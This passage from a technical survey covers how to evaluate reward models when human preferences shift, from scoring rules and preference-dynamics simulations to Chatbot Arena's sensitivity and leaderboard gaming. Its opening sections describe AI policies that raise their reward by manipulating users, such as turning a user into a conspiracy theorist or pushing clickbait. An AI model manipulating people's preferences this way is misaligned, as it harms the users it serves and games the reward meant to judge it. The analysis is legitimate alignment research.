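| Final reward | Those people end up with | A policy can do anything if it wins people over by the end |
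| Initial reward | Those people start with | A policy can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have had without the policy | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and unwanted influence is still possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, with a ban on altering them | Almost nothing except inaction may be allowed |
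| Myopic reward | Those of the current step only | Some influence pays off immediately, and the policy cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the policy may still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All sets that people could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

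In one example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original preferences give the first step a reward of −100, but once he has changed, he gives each further step +100. The total after three steps is +100, so a policy that maximizes real-time reward will convert him.

Scoring by initial preferences would protect Bob, but it fails for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A policy that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would by then hate the life and rate every step at −10. A policy that looks only one step ahead can still influence the user, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the user's disillusionment comes later.

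The rules also differ in whether they need a common scale. Real-time reward adds Bob's −100 to his later +100s, which makes sense only if the numbers are on the same scale before and after his conversion. ParetoUD avoids this problem by comparing a policy with inaction separately under each set of preferences. However, in the example of P and Q, requiring the original and later preferences to agree would leave the choice between P and Q undecided.

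Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so more data would not remove these drawbacks. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. If "agreeableness" in the example were "clear explanation", many people would say that P's users had learned to value something worthwhile. A simulation can measure how much a policy changes preferences, but not whether the change is good.

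Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. They would let a system influence people, but would limit the conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term values, and how much the person eventually regrets the outcome. The limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward, because a policy that wins the person over will leave little regret. Someone also has to decide how much conflict and regret to allow.

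Their model usefully separates beliefs from preferences by giving each its own variable. A simulated voter might switch to the answer that mentions an ambulance because they have learned that chest pain can be dangerous, while caring about safety exactly as much as before. Researchers who represent the voter with one variable would record this switch as a change in values.

### Simulations with feedback

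*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs both kinds of simulation in one framework. It simulates people using language models trained on historical texts, one for each century from the 13th to the 21st. An AI system interacts with each century's model in turn and learns from its preferences. *ProgressGym* then measures values along 19 dimensions, using 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews.

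In the PG-Follow and PG-Predict challenges, the simulated people change from century to century regardless of what the AI system does. The score measures how closely the system's values match those of the current century or, in PG-Predict, of later ones. In PG-Coevolve, the simulated people also train on the system's outputs, and the score compares those people's values with the historical record.

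One DPO approach aligned the AI system to each century's preferences, and another extended the recent trend in preferences into the future. Following current preferences scored higher when the system could not influence them (7.0 to 6.7 on PG-Follow and 31.7 to 30.1 on PG-Predict, using the better variant of each approach). Extending the trend scored higher on PG-Coevolve, where the system could influence preferences (39.0 to 36.7).

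Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and report that their historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent. The scoring also gives extra weight to later centuries, so it builds in the assumption that values improved over time. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a ranking from a simulation without influence will hold in a simulation with influence.

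Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use equations instead of language models, which makes it easier to see where a result comes from. A user holds values $V$, a personal assistant has a model $M$ of those values, and $E$ stands for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. For a single user, the equations are

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha\,(M - V) + w_{\text{learn}}\,(E - V) \qquad\qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda\,(V - M)$$

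The assistant pulls the user towards its own picture of them with strength $\alpha$, and experience pulls the user towards $E$ with strength $w_{\text{learn}}$. The assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$. If $E$ moves at a constant speed $v$, the distances eventually settle at

$$|E - V| = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w_{\text{learn}}}\,v \qquad\qquad |V - M| = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

The second distance does not depend on $\alpha$. The default settings for the simulations are $\lambda = 0.1$, $w_{\text{learn}} = 0.05$ and a speed of 0.002 per step. Putting them into the formulas gives:

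| Strength of the assistant's influence ($\alpha$) | Distance between user and assistant | Distance between user and best values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

An evaluation that compared each assistant only with its user's current preferences would give all three the same result, even though the user of the most influential assistant lags five times as far behind as the user of an assistant with no influence. Faster updating, with $\lambda = 0.5$, would shrink the lag at $\alpha = 0.4$ from 0.20 to about 0.07.

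This lag is visible in the equations only because Tomašev and colleagues specify $E$, the values that would serve the user best. Researchers who study real people have no known $E$ for comparison. Qiu and colleagues use the historical record as their reference instead. Both groups let the gold reward change, but they still need to treat something else as correct.

The strength of the influence can also affect what kind of result a simulation produces. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and an AI system that learn from one another's stated beliefs and unknowingly count the same evidence twice. Above a certain level of mutual trust, the group becomes permanently confident in a false belief. With about a hundred people, this happens when each side gives the other's belief more than a tenth of its full weight. Opposing forces exist in reality, but it is not yet known how they would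 interact with this feedback.

### The case for keeping the gold model fixed

Defenders of the fixed gold model can argue that a changing one lets researchers choose their conclusion. In the example of P and Q, suppose each round of using P moves $w$ a fixed share of the remaining distance from 0.2 to 0.8. If the share is 10%, P takes the lead after one round. If it is 1%, P takes the lead after nine rounds, so Q would still be ahead at the end of a four-round simulation. There is little direct evidence about how strongly chatbots change their users' preferences, so nobody knows which share is more realistic.

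Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting results for a range of strengths, including zero. For a four-round simulation, "P wins if each round closes more than about 2% of the gap" is a more useful finding than "P wins", because researchers could later measure whether the condition holds.

A changing gold reward also makes it harder to explain a fall in a policy's score. With a fixed gold model, only the policy's answers can be responsible. If both change, researchers need to score old and new answers with both the old and the new gold reward. In this made-up example, the figures are the share of comparisons that a policy wins against the same set of stored answers:

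| | January gold reward | July gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| January policy | 65% | 56% |
| July policy | 62% | 50% |

The score has fallen by 15 points, from 65% to 50%. By January's standard, the newer answers are 3 points worse, which leaves 12 points for the change in preferences. By July's standard, they are 6 points worse, which leaves 9. The two estimates differ by 3 points because training moved the policy further towards something that people had stopped liking. Those 3 points result from both changes together and cannot be attributed to the policy or the people alone.

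For the questions that Gao and colleagues asked, about how the size of a proxy or the number of labels affects overoptimization, these complications would bring little benefit. Other questions need a gold reward that changes:

| Research question | Suitable gold reward |
|---|---|
| Does a larger proxy or an ensemble reduce overoptimization? | Fixed, repeated with a second gold model |
| Would a ranking of policies survive a particular shift in taste? | Two fixed versions, one for each taste |
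| How often should developers collect new labels, and should they discount old ones? | Changes with time, at several speeds |
| Does a training method reward a policy for changing people? | Depends on the policy, with a control run without it |

Researchers can answer the second question without simulating how people change. They only have to score the same answers under both tastes, so it is an easy first check. If Q stays ahead at every plausible value of $w$, the speed and cause of the change do not matter for the choice between P and Q. If Q leads at some of those values and P at others, researchers next need to study people to find out how far their preferences really move.

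## Choosing between fixed, refreshed and live reference standards

An evaluator who suspects that preferences have changed can keep the old labels and accept some error, have people relabel the items, or collect new votes continuously. For tasks with checkable answers, the evaluator doesn't need preference data.

| Reference standard | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference labels | Scores from different years are comparable | The labels age |
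| Labels renewed every year or two | The labels match recent preferences | New scores are not comparable with old ones unless the versions overlap |
| Live votes | Votes and prompts are current | Voters, prompts and competing models keep changing |
| Automatically checkable answers | The verdicts hardly ever change | They say nothing about taste |

The choice of reference standard can matter more than the gap between two leading reward models. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' reactions in ordinary conversations, reports that InternLM2-20B-Reward scores 90.2 on RewardBench, 63.0 on PPE's checkable answers and 61.0 on PPE's human votes.

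### Renewing labels without losing the series

Researchers tend to replace an old benchmark instead of relabelling it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists at least eight preference benchmarks released between June 2023 and October 2025. Their labels come from majority votes, single raters, upvotes on social media, or people working with AI. Each new set has its own items, so its scores do not continue any earlier series. Older sets also stay in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) still tests on PPE's votes, which were nearly two years old by then.

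A benchmark can stay current and remain comparable with earlier versions if each new version includes some old items with both their old and new labels. Suppose a reward model scores 84% on the old items with the old labels, 80% on the same items with new labels, and 74% on newly written items. Changed labels explain 4 points of the 10-point drop, and the new prompts and answers explain the other 6. The 80% score is needed to separate these two causes.

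Anyone can score an open reward model from 2024 against labels from 2026, so much of a benchmark's earlier results can be recomputed after relabelling. Models that their developers have withdrawn can't be rescored. Subtracting the other models' average drop from a withdrawn model's old score would give only a rough estimate of its new score, because outdated labels favour some reward models more than others.

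Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried a less laborious way to refresh a benchmark, which keeps the labels and changes how much each question counts. They fitted a weight for each question so that the weighted totals ranked language models in the order of a target preference. The loss has the same form as the one used to train reward models, but it compares two language models' totals instead of two answers' scores.

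The weights were fitted on smaller models and tested on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 54.2% to 77.8% for one target and from 48.0% to 62.0% for another. The second result was no better than using the single existing task that best matched the target.

The targets came from reward models, so the experiment does not show that reweighting can follow a real change in people's preferences. It also required about 1,000 language models and 5,000 questions. Twenty models were enough only when the researchers already knew which twenty to choose. Gathering about 1,000 reward models for a benchmark would be hard, since the check of RewardBench 2 against best-of-n results covered only 113.

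### When two votes decide first place

Live voting avoids the problem of old labels because people keep supplying new ones. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also gives a dependable ranking, using Chatbot Arena and several similar data sets. For each pair of neighbouring models, they estimated how much every vote contributed to the gap between the two scores, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the whole ranking.

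In a historical release of Chatbot Arena data, removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the two had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Upsets have this much influence because the Bradley-Terry fit weights each vote by how surprising the result is. A loss with a predicted probability of 10% lowers a model's score almost twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model. By a rough calculation, deleting one such upset from a model with 7,000 votes raises its score by about 0.1 points on Arena's scale, and deleting two raises it by about 0.2 points. If that is enough to change the order, voters would have preferred the leader about 50.03% of the time, so the top two models were practically tied even though the leaderboard ranked one above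 the other.

Other rankings were less sensitive:

| Data | Who judged | Votes or games removed to swap first and second place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) |
| Basketball (NBA) | – | 17 of 109,892 (0.015%) |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 (0.018%) |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 (1.7%) |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) |

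Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models, which may have differed more in performance.

Fixed benchmarks can be fragile in the same way. On RewardBench 2, one item in Precise Instruction Following is worth about 0.1 points of the final score, so removing five of the 1,865 items could erase a half-point lead. Publishers of either kind of ranking should report near-ties as ties. The top three text models on Arena were still close at the start of September 2026, scoring 1507, 1505 and 1504, with margins of error of about 4 or 5 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site.

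### Private tests and the published score

A developer can also influence a live ranking by choosing which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models, and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under anonymous names and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 such variants in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025.

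To see what a developer could gain, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap. With margins that wide, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from this kind of luck. Publishing the better of two such scores adds about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds about 22.

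More votes shrink the benefit. LMArena estimates it at 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena rightly objects to a much larger estimate, around 100 points, because it came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as an unfair gain. Suppose ten variants differ in true appeal to Arena voters with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The highest measured score will be about 17 points above the variants' true average. Roughly 14 of those points reflect real appeal to Arena voters, and the other 3 are luck that new votes will remove. LMArena regards the 14 points as the benefit of a good benchmark, since it helps developers find their best model. A rival that tested only one variant would see them as an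 advantage that came from access to voters.

A model version chosen to please Arena voters may also differ from the one the public receives. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Access to Arena's prompts may also help a model score higher. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge, so the result does not measure live votes. But live prompts are not always new, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January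 2025.

Both sides have a stake in the ranking. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters models in it. Arena, formerly LMArena, sells evaluation services to model developers and had annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises to publish a list of retired models. It marks scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had called for publishing all scores and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

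### A live standard has a history too

Scores from different months of a live ranking do not measure quite the same thing. Singh and colleagues report that Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If Arena retires a model before such a change, its score still reflects the old mix of prompts. In their simulation, retiring one of four models halfway through a shift between two kinds of task changed the final ranking of all four.

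The operator also changes how it counts votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that from 12 May 2026 the rankings included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site had turned into comparisons. These chats had longer and harder prompts, with more coding. The new votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a correction for each bias. It also added votes of this kind from the previous two months, so some scores moved for reasons unrelated to the models or to current preferences.

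A developer who cites a live score should save the date, the number of votes, the margin of error and the rules in force at the time. Arena's public log makes much of this possible, and many fixed benchmarks document their labels less well.

Voters compare language models' answers, so using live votes to evaluate a reward model takes another step. The easier option is to collect a recent batch of votes and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. A more demanding option is to train a policy against each reward model and have people vote on the policies' answers, as in PPE.

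### Matching the standard to the decision

To pick a reward model for best-of-n on checkable tasks, a developer should test candidates on checkable answers from the policy that will be deployed. The date of anyone's preferences is irrelevant to this choice. Benchmark accuracy is a weak substitute, even when the benchmark resembles the task. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes small reward models for questions about images, whose benchmark ranking did not predict how useful they were for choosing among sampled answers. In some cases they beat a majority vote among the answers by 7 to 11 points, but a method that needed no reward training did equally well. A developer should therefore include such simple methods in the test, at the same n as the finished system.

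Tracking progress over years requires a standard that does not change. Live approval is particularly unsuitable. In figures from Chen and colleagues, a typical Arena model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Models had improved enormously, but voters' expectations rose with them. A fixed set with mostly checkable answers would have recorded the improvement, at least until the best models neared the maximum score. Preference items can stay in the set if their scores are reported separately, with the date of the labels.

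A researcher comparing two training algorithms can usually use old labels or a fixed gold model. If both algorithms start from the same base model and learn from the same data, outdated labels are likely to affect them about equally. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds is more important than updating the labels. However, an algorithm designed for changing preferences needs a test in which preferences change.

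Showing that a model satisfies today's users requires current votes from those users on the trained policy's answers. Arena voters may be a poor substitute. Singh and colleagues cite a count of topics in 33,000 Arena conversations, which included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. These conversations would be just as unrepresentative of the questions that users of a legal publisher or a hospital ask.

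Voters should also say whether they would accept the better answer, since it may still be unsatisfactory. Each round should include an unchanged older model so that evaluators can correct for rising expectations. Confirming small differences takes many votes. If users prefer the new model 52% of the time, detecting that with 80% probability takes about 4,900 independent votes.

### A sample report

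*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives the release date, subject and label source of each benchmark it lists, which is more than many papers do. Readers need further details to judge whether the labels are still valid. The following report is about Heron, an invented reward model that an insurance company wants to use to choose replies to customers' letters. Heron and its rival, Plover, each have 8 billion parameters.

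| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose Heron or Plover for best-of-8 sampling |
| Test set | 1,000 pairs of replies, drawn at random from a 2024 benchmark |
| Dates of labels | Old: March 2024. New: October 2026 |
| Who labelled | Three customers per pair, by majority. New customers in 2026, with the 2024 instructions |
| Help from AI | None in 2024. In 2026, customers worked in a supervised session without chatbots |
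| Who wrote the replies | Four language models from 2023 and 2024. One shares a base model with Heron and wrote at least one reply in 300 pairs |
| Repeat agreement | 88% when the 2026 customers judged the pairs again after five days |
| Agreement of old and new labels | 82% |
| Estimated share of preferences that changed | 8% (95% interval about 4% to 12%) |
| Score on old labels | Heron 84.0%, Plover 82.0% |
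| Score on new labels | Heron 80.0%, Plover 82.8% |
| Did the ranking hold? | No. Plover now leads by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.7 to 4.9) |
| Check for a link to Heron's base model | On the 700 pairs without that model's replies, Plover leads by 2.6 points |
| Recommendation | Use Plover, after a trial on eight replies per letter from the company's current policy |

The 2024 and 2026 labels differ on 18% of pairs, but the 2026 customers reversed 12% of their own majority verdicts within five days. Correcting for this inconsistency gives an estimate that preferences changed on about 8% of pairs, or (0.18 − 0.12)/(1 − 2 × 0.12). This assumes that the 2024 customers were as consistent as the 2026 customers and that the two groups had similar tastes to begin with.
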